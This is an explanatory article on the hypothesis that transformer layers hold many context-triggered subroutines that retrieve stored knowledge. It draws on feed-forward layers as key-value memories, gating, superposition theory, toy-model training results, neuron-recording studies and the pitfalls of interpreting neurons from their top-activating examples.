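# Do transformer layers retrieve knowledge by context-triggered subroutines?

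## The hypothesis and the parts of a transformer it describes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Most are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017 that consists of a stack of layers. The layers share one design but differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading the weights does not reveal what a particular layer contributes, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

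According to one hypothesis, training leaves each layer of a transformer with many stored patterns. When the model processes text, the patterns that fit the current context activate and the rest stay mostly inactive. What the active patterns add to the model's working state affects which patterns fit in the next layer, and this repeats through the layers until the model produces a prediction. If this is right, a model such as GPT-3 is something like a library of small routines that trigger one another.

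A subroutine here is a learned piece of computation, in one or more components, that does a recognisable job on some inputs and little on others. The term is borrowed loosely from programming, since nobody wrote these routines and no instruction calls them by name. In a model like GPT-3, the hardware multiplies by every weight for every input, so a routine that is "off" still runs but produces output close to zero.

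### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-3). For each token position, the model keeps one vector, called the residual stream, which in GPT-3 is a list of 12,288 numbers. The vector starts as the token's entry in a table, combined with information about the token's position. Every layer then reads from the vector and adds to it.

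*Transformers for software engineers*, an essay by an engineer on Anthropic's interpretability team, treats this vector as an opaque data structure with two operations. A component can query the stream by taking its dot product with a vector of its own (multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the products), which gives one number for how far the stream points in that vector's direction. A component can also update the stream by adding a vector to it. Nothing overwrites the stream, so a later layer can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

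A feature is a direction in the stream that stands for a recognisable property of the input, such as being in French, though the stream's individual entries need not mean anything. A space of 12,288 dimensions has only 12,288 directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The Anthropic essay reports a suspicion that transformers use these extra directions to store far more features than the stream has dimensions, with some noise as a result. This overlapping storage is called superposition. Subroutines may overlap in the same way. If they do, no subroutine can be identified with a single neuron or head, which complicates any attempt to count them.

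Each layer first applies its attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a short vector (128 numbers in GPT-3) from the residual stream, compares it with a similar vector from each position up to and including the current one, and turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes another set of short vectors from those positions in these proportions, converts the mixture back to full width and adds it to the stream. Separate weights determine which positions a head reads from and what it copies from them.

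The feed-forward layer, often called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), comes next and processes each position separately through a wide row of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of its reading vector with the stream, passes the result through an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero or nearly zero, and adds its writing vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the reading vector the neuron's key and the writing vector its value, because they take the whole layer to work as a memory. (The "keys" and "values" in attention heads are different.) At each position, all the neurons in a layer read the same vector at the same time, so one neuron can influence another only through the stream, in a later layer.

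After the last layer, the model queries the stream once for each vocabulary entry and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives GPT-3's number of layers, width, number of attention heads and context length. The totals below come from multiplying these figures.

| Part of GPT-3 | Number |
|---|---|
| Layers | 96 |
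| Width of the residual stream | 12,288 |
| Attention heads | 96 per layer, 9,216 in all |
| Neurons | 49,152 per layer, about 4.7 million in all |
| Weights in attention heads | about 58 billion |
| Weights in feed-forward layers | about 116 billion |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens |

Two-thirds of the 175 billion weights are therefore in the feed-forward layers, which is one reason people tend to look there first for stored knowledge. For a full-length input, the model computes nearly ten billion neuron activations. In effect, the hypothesis is that the great majority of these could be set to zero for any given next word with little change to the prediction.

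The architecture also restricts which routines can trigger which others. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist illustrates this in *information flow in transformers* with the text "Fido is a", where the next word is plausibly "dog". The token "a" isn't enough to predict that, so the model needs information from the position of "Fido". Heads in the first layer can retrieve only a representation of "Fido" computed without the other words. Heads in later layers can retrieve a more processed representation, but fewer layers remain to use it. In general, a head reads what earlier positions held at the same depth. A result that appears in layer 80 therefore cannot reach layer 20 at any position, even when the model has already finished processing the earlier token, unless the model outputs a token, which is then processed from the first layer.

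Early layers cannot use the results of late layers for earlier tokens, even though those results are already in memory during generation. This restriction lets training process all positions of a text in parallel. Without it, the computer would have to finish each token before starting the next. Under the hypothesis, triggering can therefore run only from lower layers to higher ones, at the same position or a later one.

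### Byrnes's guess about GPT-3

The closest early statement of the idea is *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, a 2020 post by Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neocortex and AI safety. The post begins by describing the neocortex as a "society" of generative models, each a small piece of knowledge that makes predictions. Some predict sensory input, but more often they predict whether other models will be active. For example, an active "bird" model weakly predicts that the "is flying" model is active too. A "purple jar" model can predict "purple" and "jar" together because the two do not conflict. There is no "stationary dancing" model because "stationary" and "dancing" make contradictory predictions.

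Understanding an input then means finding the set of models that fits it best. A first pass activates promising candidates. After that, as Byrnes puts it, "Contradictory models fight it out. New models get awakened. Redundant models go away". He hypothesizes that GPT-3 learns to approximate more or less exactly this process.

Byrnes was fairly comfortable with the more specific idea that one trained transformer layer can approximate one round of message-passing in a probabilistic graphical model. In such a model, each node stands for an uncertain quantity, and links join related quantities. Message-passing computes the probabilities in repeated rounds. In each round, every node sends its neighbours a summary of its current state, then revises that state using the summaries it receives. Byrnes thought the transformer architecture suited this process. Later rounds of message-passing often make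 small corrections, and residual connections let later layers make small additions. Attention could represent a graph in which most nodes have few links. GPT-3's 96 layers allow many rounds, though he also expected their fixed number to limit how far the search could go.

Byrnes gives reasons to think that a transformer could run such a process, but no measurements from inside GPT-3 to show that it does. He labelled the post "Very low confidence", wrote that he had almost deleted it instead of publishing it, and said that he had not thought the hypothesis through in any detail. He also pointed out that the same architecture can do many other calculations that have nothing to do with generative models. In 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume that he still agrees with all or even most of the post. It is best read as a clear early statement of the hypothesis, and the later evidence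 does not depend on its authority.

Later versions mostly drop the neuroscience. In the "heuristics hypothesis" of *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, each layer contains several simple learned functions, including lookups, whose outputs later layers use. *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from early 2026, describes language models as lookup-table-like collections of shallow circuits in superposition, with some quick and highly parallel process selecting the circuit that suits the problem. The post mostly treats a whole pass through the network as one circuit. A commenter objected that the circuits should be much shorter, with many in series and each output determining which one triggers next. This is very nearly the hypothesis itself. Both the post and the comment are informed opinions about what researchers would find.

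The phrase "lookup table" is also used for a claim about behaviour, which is easy to confuse with this hypothesis. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a model can do only the tasks that closely resemble something in its training data. The standard example compares chess with "chmess", which is chess with altered rules. The theory predicts that the unfamiliar rules would harm a model's play more than a person's, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. A network could behave that way without having any separable parts, and a network made entirely of subroutines might still handle a new task by combining old ones.

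### Four claims

As stated, the hypothesis is too vague to test because it combines four claims, any of which could be false on its own. To separate them, suppose a model completes "The author of *Middlemarch* was born in" with "Nuneaton". If the full hypothesis is right, something in the lower layers responds to the title by adding "George Eliot" to the residual stream. "George Eliot" and "born in" together then trigger something in the higher layers that adds "Nuneaton".

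Selectivity is the claim that few learned parts matter on any one input. If so, most of GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons would not affect its predictions about Nuneaton. Recording which neurons are active cannot test this claim, because a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the output. The direct test is ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output with a neutral value, such as its average over many texts. If the prediction stays the same, the model did not need that component on that input, although another component may have compensated for its loss.

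Whether a transformer uses only a few of its parts on a given input depends on what counts as a part. If subroutines lie in superposition, each spread thinly over thousands of neurons, many neurons could be active on an input that needs only a handful of subroutines. Superposition also gives a theoretical reason to expect selectivity, because overlapping subroutines interfere with one another unless few are active at a time. But if researchers can redefine the parts after each failed test, they can always find a division that looks sparse, and the claim can't be refuted. A fair test therefore has to fix the parts, or the method of finding them, in advance.

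The second claim, triggering, is that recognisable context decides which parts matter. A network could be highly selective and still not fit this claim if no person could describe the conditions under which its parts switch on. The demanding version of the claim requires a description to predict both when a part responds and when it doesn't. A part that supposedly detects mentions of Victorian novels should respond to them in text that wasn't used to find it, and should not respond to recipes. Lists of the passages that activate a neuron most, a common form of evidence, help test the first requirement but provide little evidence about the second.

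The hypothesis also makes a claim about content, that the parts deliver stored knowledge. The word "retrieve" is accurate only if this claim holds. A head that copies a name from earlier in the prompt may be selective, and a recognisable context may trigger it, but it holds no fact about the person named. The same is true of neurons that adjust grammar, or that mark a stretch of text so that other components treat it differently. To support the claim, an experimenter has to show that the weights of the part in question store the link from George Eliot to Nuneaton, and that the part does more than pass along a signal from elsewhere.

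Coupling, the last of the four, is the claim that parts switch other parts on and off. A weak form of this is true of every transformer, because all layers share the stream and anything an early layer adds can change what a later one computes. The hypothesis needs a stronger form called gating, in which one quantity controls how much of another passes through. The post *rotations in superposition*, a theoretical study of packing many small circuits into one network, gives each circuit an explicit "on-indicator" for this purpose. A comment on the post cites a natural candidate in GPT-2 Small, where a single first-layer neuron that detects entities appears to control a much more complicated circuit for looking up facts.

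Experiments on coupling rely heavily on activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. Any change in a later component or in the output is an effect of the copied activation. In the *Middlemarch* case, one could take the activation that carries the author's name in a prompt about *Emma*, copy it into the *Middlemarch* run, and see whether the components that supply "Nuneaton" become inactive and the answer changes to Jane Austen's birthplace.

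Three rival accounts are compatible with the same architecture but predict different results. The first is that computation is dense and distributed, so nearly every component contributes a little to nearly every prediction, and any division into subroutines is imposed by the investigator. The second is that the layers gradually refine a single guess. The plots in *interpreting GPT* suggest this, since they show the model's leading candidate converging over the layers and then sharpening near the end. The third is that the model averages over compressed memories, blending faint traces of a huge number of similar training texts. It would then retrieve stored knowledge, but not from any small set of parts.

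## What the equations of a layer allow

A whole feed-forward layer fits on one line. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* gives it, without the bias terms, as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where x is the residual stream at one position. Each row of K is one neuron's key, and the same row of V is that neuron's value. Multiplying x by Kᵀ takes all the dot products at once, the activation function f acts on each of them separately, and multiplying by V adds up the scaled values.

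This is almost the equation of a key-value memory, a component that researchers had already built into neural networks on purpose:

MN(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the coefficients are positive and sum to one. The memory returns almost only one key's value if x matches that key far better than the rest, and a blend of values if x matches several keys about equally. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) turns one equation into the other by dropping the biases and replacing the activation function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with a softmax. Geva and colleagues credit that paper with the observation and call the softmax the only difference between the equations.

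With a softmax, the coefficients sum to one, so a better match with one key takes weight from all the others, and the memory returns something even when nothing matches well. The coefficients in a feed-forward layer have no fixed total. Hundreds of neurons can fire strongly together, or none may fire, in which case the layer adds only a constant. This fits the hypothesis in that two subroutines that both suit the context can run side by side. It fits Byrnes's version less well, because his contradictory models have to suppress one another, and no neuron in a feed-forward layer can suppress another in the same layer.

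Sukhbaatar and colleagues then built the memory version, a transformer with no feed-forward layers. Each attention layer holds learned key-value pairs that stay the same for every input, and a single softmax in each head weights these pairs together with the positions in the text. Models with 18 and 36 such layers were competitive with standard transformers at predicting text character by character, so an explicit memory can replace the feed-forward layers. But as Geva and colleagues remark, the experiment provides little evidence about what an ordinary feed-forward layer does.

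The equation FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V is not by itself evidence for the hypothesis, because any network with two layers of weights fits it. K and V are only names for the two weight matrices, so a network that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit has keys and values, and so does an untrained network with random weights. The equation also doesn't require that only a few neurons fire on a given input, or that the ones that fire have anything recognisable in common.

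The nonlinearity f makes individual neurons definite objects to study. If f(z) = z, the layer would reduce to multiplication by the single matrix KᵀV. Infinitely many choices of K and V give the same product, so one could rewrite the keys and values without changing the layer's behaviour. ReLU removes most of this freedom. One can still double a key and its bias while halving the value, or reorder the neurons, but one cannot in general blend two neurons into a new pair. It therefore makes sense to ask what each neuron responds to, and Geva and colleagues recorded neurons to find out.

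### A neuron as a rule

Suppose three directions in the residual stream represent "capital asked", "subject is France" and "fictional setting", and we describe an input by its strength along each. Suppose also that a ReLU neuron has the key (1, 1, −1), a bias of −1.5, and a value that raises the score of "Paris".

| Context | Input | Dot product with key | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
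| Capital asked, subject is France | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capital asked, subject is another country | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Capital asked, subject is France, fictional setting | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires when someone asks for a capital and the subject is France, unless the setting is fictional. The bias makes the neuron require both of the first two features. With a bias of −0.5, either one would be enough.

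The third row shows how context can switch a neuron off. Suppose an attention head finds "once upon a time" at the start of the prompt and adds the "fictional setting" direction to the stream before the neuron reads it. The neuron's output drops from 0.5 to 0. The head needs no information about France to do this, and the same addition would switch off every neuron whose key has a large enough negative entry for that direction. This is the simplest form of gating that the equations allow, and it is gradual, since a "fictional setting" signal of 0.3 lowers the output only to 0.2.

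The rule works only while the strengths stay close to 0 and 1, and in real layers they vary more than that. An input of (2, 0, 0), a very strong sign that someone wants a capital but no sign of France, produces 0.5, just like the correct match. Transformers limit the problem with layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before a component reads it. But rescaling also creates a second way to switch the neuron off, because when the overall size is fixed, a large contribution in an unrelated direction shrinks everything else. If it shrinks the first two strengths from 1 to 0.7, their sum no longer reaches 1.5 and the neuron goes off, although nothing in the text suggests fiction.

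The labels on the three directions are also an assumption. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore have to find the meaningful directions by experiment.

### How far off is "off"?

An activation function is itself a gate. ReLU multiplies its input z by 1 if z is positive and by 0 otherwise. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed GELU, a softer function that multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution falls below z. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) describes GELU as widely adopted and explains that its output can be read as the average result of a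 gate that opens at random with probability Φ(z). The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) explains that SiLU has the same form, with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in place of Φ(z).

| Input z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

In both contexts where the Paris neuron should be off, its input to the activation function is −0.5. A GELU neuron would output about −0.15 and a SiLU neuron about −0.19. Both outputs are negative, so the neuron subtracts its value from the stream and makes "Paris" less likely. With GELU, this push is a little under half as strong as the opposite push when the neuron is on, and with SiLU it is about three-fifths as strong.

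Training can widen the gap. If the key and bias in the example were six times as large, the inputs to the activation function would be 3 and −3. The GELU neuron would then output almost exactly 3 or almost exactly 0, but the SiLU neuron would still output −0.14 at −3. In most models, then, "off" is a matter of degree. The number of active neurons in a GELU model depends on the cutoff chosen, whereas ReLU has a natural cutoff at zero.

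### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head also pairs a trigger with a response, but it uses two positions in the text. Elhage and colleagues separate each head into two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit, the matrix W_QᵀW_K, supplies the scores that set the head's reading proportions. The output-value (OV) circuit, the matrix W_OW_V, takes the stream at a position and returns what the head would add if it read only from there. In GPT-3 both matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, but each passes information through only 128 numbers, so a head can match on or copy at most 128 independent directions.

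Once the proportions are set, the head's contribution is a fixed linear function of the vectors it reads. The current position affects how much the head copies from "France", but not what it copies. A single head reading the same "France" vector therefore cannot add "Paris" when the current word calls for a capital and "euro" when it calls for a currency. It could add a mixture that raises both, and another head or a neuron could then select one.

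Unlike a ReLU neuron, which can output zero, an attention head always reads from at least one position, because its attention weights sum to one. It contributes almost nothing only when its OV circuit returns almost nothing for the positions it reads, or when the contributions from those positions cancel.

Attention heads can store associations as well as move information. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers amounts to a table of word pairs combined with tables of "skip-trigrams". In a skip-trigram, a head at token B attends to an earlier token A and raises the probability of token C. The head's QK circuit stores the link between B and A, and its OV circuit stores the link from A to C. The table of word pairs needs no layers, because a token's entry in the input table feeds directly into the final scores. Elhage and colleagues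 give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. Some of a transformer's knowledge may therefore lie outside the feed-forward layers. The path from "Barack" to "Obama" has no gate, so this association reaches the output without being triggered.

### The cost of a chain

All the neurons in a layer read the stream at the same time, so a fiction detector in layer 40 cannot switch off a Paris neuron in layer 40. The detector would have to be a neuron in layer 39 or lower, or an attention head in layer 40 or lower, since each layer's heads run before its neurons. In GPT-3, a chain in which each neuron triggers the next can include at most 96 neurons, and a chain that alternates between heads and neurons can have up to 192 steps.

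The order of the layers that hold the facts also matters. If training put George Eliot's birthplace in layer 10 and the link from *Middlemarch* to George Eliot in layer 30, the model could answer a direct question about her birthplace but could not work out in one pass where the author of *Middlemarch* was born. It would need a second copy of the birthplace in a later layer. A computer program doesn't have this restriction, because it can call the same routine at any point.

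If we ignore layer normalisation, the strength of one neuron's effect on a later one is the dot product of the earlier neuron's value with the later neuron's key. This is an example of what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. If the fiction detector's value is one unit along the "fictional setting" direction, its virtual weight to the Paris neuron is −1, so each unit of the detector's activation lowers the Paris neuron's input by one.

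GPT-3 has 4,560 pairs of layers, each with about 2.4 billion pairs of neurons, which makes 11 trillion virtual weights. Training cannot set these independently, because the model has only 175 billion actual weights. Hardly any of the virtual weights will be exactly zero, so nearly every neuron is coupled, in the weak sense, to every neuron in the layers above it. A nonzero connection is therefore not evidence of gating. Only a few connections could be large enough to push a later neuron across its threshold despite the combined effect of all the others.

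Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of another way to switch neurons off. In some neurons the value points nearly opposite to the key, so the neuron reads a direction and then subtracts it. They suggest that such neurons free up space in the stream, and that some may do so only in certain contexts. A neuron that erased "subject is France" would switch off every later neuron that depends on that information.

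Space in the residual stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, at the middle of a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream has to carry information from all of these neurons to just as many in the layers above.

### Sharing weights between subroutines

Superposition is the proposed answer to this shortage. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small networks that had to represent many features in few dimensions. In the smallest case, a network can store two features in one number, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative value, and use one ReLU to read each sign. This fails only when both features are present. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), recovery approaches perfect as the features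 become rarer, while a readout without the ReLU always misses at least half of each feature's variance.

Storing features in this way is cheap, but a library of subroutines also has to compute new features from old ones.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) tests this with the simple task of finding the logical AND of every pair among m yes-or-no features. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, much like the Paris neuron without its third input, so 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that the neuron fires whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether A and B are both present, one averages the neurons connected to both. Some of these also fire for other reasons, for instance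 because C and D are present and in the same subset. But if only a few features are present at once, most of the averaged neurons don't fire for other reasons, and the error stays small.

For a fixed limit on how many features are present together, the number of neurons needed then grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, the total number of features. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of m. These formulas describe very large m and can be misleading at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues note that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. With an allowed error of 0.1 and the unknown constant set to one, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair of features.

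*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a single layer of gates that read from randomly chosen feature directions. Because the gates share what they read, a rare input can make many of them wrong at once. Keeping the expected number of errors near zero can therefore take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability.

Chains make the problem harder. Hänni and colleagues sketch a deep version in which a correcting layer follows each computing layer and cleans up the stored features before the next step. Under this scheme, each link in a chain would need two layers instead of one.

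They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes all the pairwise ANDs readable, if one chooses the readout to suit the weights. So if a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) detects "capital asked AND subject is France", that doesn't show that the model learned this combination or that any later layer uses it.

#### How many will fit

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to set an upper limit on the number of features a network can compute. If one network design must be able to compute any list of ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights, then each ordered list needs a different setting of the weights. A thousand ANDs have 1,000! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500, to specify the order. For m′ outputs the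 requirement grows as m′ log m′. A layer with n neurons and n inputs has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a network with a fixed number of such layers can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

With all constants set to one, the bound is about 7.5 million features for layers 10,000 neurons wide. This is far more than one per neuron, but far fewer than the exponential number the same layer could store. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the bound, which still holds when they allow errors on some inputs.

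The limit applies to designs that must handle every list in the family. As Shi and colleagues point out, one particular function may need much less. This is why the construction by Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than the bound seems to permit. It always computes the same list, all the pairs, which is regular enough to describe in a few bits. Most facts about the world are less regular. No formula gives the birthplaces of novelists, so a model that stores them has to use weights for each one, and the counting argument seems a fair guide to how many it needs.

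In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) moved from single gates to whole small networks, which are closer to the subroutines in the hypothesis. They proposed a way to pack T unrelated networks into one large network, provided that only a few run on any input. Several neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a small network, and their average gives its activation. The number of small networks that fit depends on the number of weights in the large network, not on the number of neurons. A single GPT-3 neuron has 24,576 weights, probably far more than a simple association needs, so sharing neurons could bring a large gain.

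Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, found that part of the original scheme's mathematics was wrong and that errors grow too quickly from layer to layer. Active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. The inactive circuits process this leakage with their own weights and pass it back as noise. Unless this noise is suppressed, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, where T is the number of circuits, d the width of each circuit and D the width of the large network. If the circuits together need twice as many neurons as the network has, ten layers multiply the error by about 32.

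The corrected scheme requires every inactive circuit to ignore small disturbances. In a ReLU network this means keeping its neurons' inputs below zero, where a small change has no effect on the output. (GELU has no perfectly flat region, though it comes close for strongly negative inputs.) The maximum number of circuits, up to logarithmic factors, is then

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

where z is the number of circuits active at once. Capacity still grows with the number of weights, so the main conclusion of the 2024 post survived. But the correction gives the idea of an "off" subroutine a more definite meaning. It has to resist being switched on by accident, and this resistance is what allows many subroutines to share a network across several layers.

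*Rotations in superposition* describes a network 1,000 neurons wide, with weights set by hand to contain 557 circuits. Each circuit was four neurons wide and rotated a two-dimensional vector once per layer if its on-indicator was 1. With one circuit active, the formula suggests room for about 62,500 circuits, before logarithms and constants, but the network already performed poorly with 557. On inputs with up to three active circuits, the average circuit beat a trivial guess for only three of the five rotations. With three active, at least one circuit failed on its first rotation.

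Once noise pushed some inactive on-indicators over their thresholds, more neurons came on and let through more noise. The errors compounded in what the post calls a "seizure". The network's builders think active error correction would help, but they doubt that many more independent circuits would fit.

Language models nevertheless memorise an enormous number of facts. The post suggests two possible reasons, both labelled as speculation. First, many lookups may be shallow, which gives errors less chance to build up. Second, many lookups may not be independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons for every prompt with that answer. A model like GPT-2 might then contain not many more independent circuits than neurons, and the "library of small routines" would have fewer and more general entries than the number of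 known facts suggests.

The theory gives another reason not to judge selectivity by counting active neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq report that about 20% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons are active at a time, far more than in their construction. They don't regard this as a contradiction. Two ReLU neurons can together compute ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1, and both neurons are on when z is above 1. A network could therefore suppress noise while its neurons are active. They tentatively expect each circuit to use only a small part of the network's neurons.

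### What small networks learn

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found a case where it did. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, nearly all zero at any one time. One neuron can do this perfectly for one input. A network that did this for 50 inputs and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.0833, per nonzero input. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

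Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the design. The model represented its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, which mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, so the network was in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small numbers. Without M, the network did no better than 0.0833, and a network trained with M fell back to that level after further training without it. Larger entries in M also increased the advantage, up to a point. How the network uses M remains unclear, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. But removing M is a direct test of the supposed example, and the example failed it.

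A modified version of the model probably does compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the source of the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. This weights large errors much more heavily, so ignoring half of the inputs greatly increases the loss. The network learned to handle all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. When the experimenters moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input's output in every pair tested. The best baseline without superposition had 26 times the network's loss.

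That is a trained example of subroutines that share neurons but have separate triggers. However, its outputs are systematically too small, it has only one layer of neurons, and each "subroutine" is a single ReLU. Training on the same task with squared error again produced the solution that handles half of the inputs and ignores the rest. Language models are not trained with either loss, so the experiment shows that training can produce subroutines with shared neurons and separate triggers, but it doesn't show whether language model training does.

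Training can also produce a method quite different from the sparse one of Hänni and colleagues. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the pairwise AND task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them present at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. The networks solved the task with every neuron reading every input, using one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25, assigned apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups according to their two weights. Adding the average activations of the two groups whose two weights are equal, and subtracting those of the two groups whose weights differ, gives approximately zero unless both inputs are present. This holds for every pair, so every neuron contributes to every output. Even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own, training did not divide them up that way.

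A network like this computes thousands of distinct functions, each with a clear trigger, but none of them has a small set of neurons to itself. Someone looking at neurons one at a time would find it hard to distinguish this from the dense, distributed computation that the hypothesis rules out.

Linsefors and Bushnaq give a reason to expect deeper networks to differ. In their analysis, the worst noise first appears in the second layer, so a network with only one layer of neurons does not have to suppress it. In a preliminary test by Linsefors, one-layer toy networks learned sparse connections between circuits and neurons only when Linsefors added noise to their inputs to imitate the position of a later layer. The test used squared error, which Linsefors thinks is probably the wrong loss for encouraging superposition, and the work was still in progress when the post appeared.

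## What neurons respond to when they are recorded

Toy networks leave open what an ordinary language model learns. The most direct way to find out is to run text through such a model and record its neurons. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva and colleagues did this with a model that had 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons and was trained on just over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and searched the training text for the 25 prefixes that made each neuron fire most strongly. (A prefix is the start of a sentence up to any word, so "I love dogs" has three: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 prefixes, and labelled each pattern shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (a common topic).

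The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, these patterns covered 65 to 80% of the prefixes. One neuron in layer 5 had 25 prefixes, 21 of which end in "press". Some of these are about pushing buttons ("The player is able to press") and others about journalists ("At the post-match press"). A neuron in layer 16 responded to sentences that were about television shows but shared few words. Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns in layers 10 to 16. A second test on 1,600 neurons supported this. Removing the last token of a prefix changed a neuron's activation more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

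These results fit the hypothesis well, but those for the neurons' values fit it less well. To read a value, Geva and colleagues scored it against every vocabulary entry, as if it were the final residual stream. In a simple lookup table, the top-scoring token would be the word that follows the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and they matched for at most 3.5% of neurons in any upper layer. Guessing among some 270,000 tokens would match only 0.0004% of the time, so keys and values are related, but the lookup-table prediction fails for most neurons.

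The test is harsh because it uses a single prefix and requires the exact word. It also assumes that directions mean the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, which may be why the lower layers did so badly. By a looser standard, 46 of the 100 neurons with the most confident values matched the next word in at least one of their top 50 prefixes. Set phrases did best. For example, one neuron in layer 15 favours the word "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top prefixes, as in "owing in large part".

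Geva and colleagues then ran 4,000 unfamiliar prefixes through the model. A typical prefix activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The exceptions often involved very common words such as "the", or prefixes of fewer than five tokens, and Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may hold ready-made predictions for these.

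Two neurons are enough to produce the effect behind the 68% figure, so the figure doesn't show that hundreds of neurons contribute to every prediction. Suppose one neuron's value gives "cat" the highest score and "dog" the second highest, and another's gives "cow" the highest and "dog" the second highest. The sum of the two values can give "dog" the highest score.

The behaviour of whole layers seems to fit the rival account better, in which the model gradually refines a guess. For about a third of the prefixes, the model's final prediction was already its top prediction after the bottom few layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top prediction, the new one was usually a compromise between the layer's output and what the residual stream already held, and rarely the token that the layer's output alone ranked highest.

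### Why top examples mislead

A list of top examples can suggest a misleading pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by individual entries of the 768-number vector that a Google model uses to represent a sentence. For entry 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels had characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

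A researcher who had looked at only one of these collections would have confidently given entry 221 the wrong label. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for single entries, compared with 14% of lists of ten random sentences, but they also found one in 82% of the lists for randomly chosen directions. Each entry showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four collections.

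Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction is meaningless.

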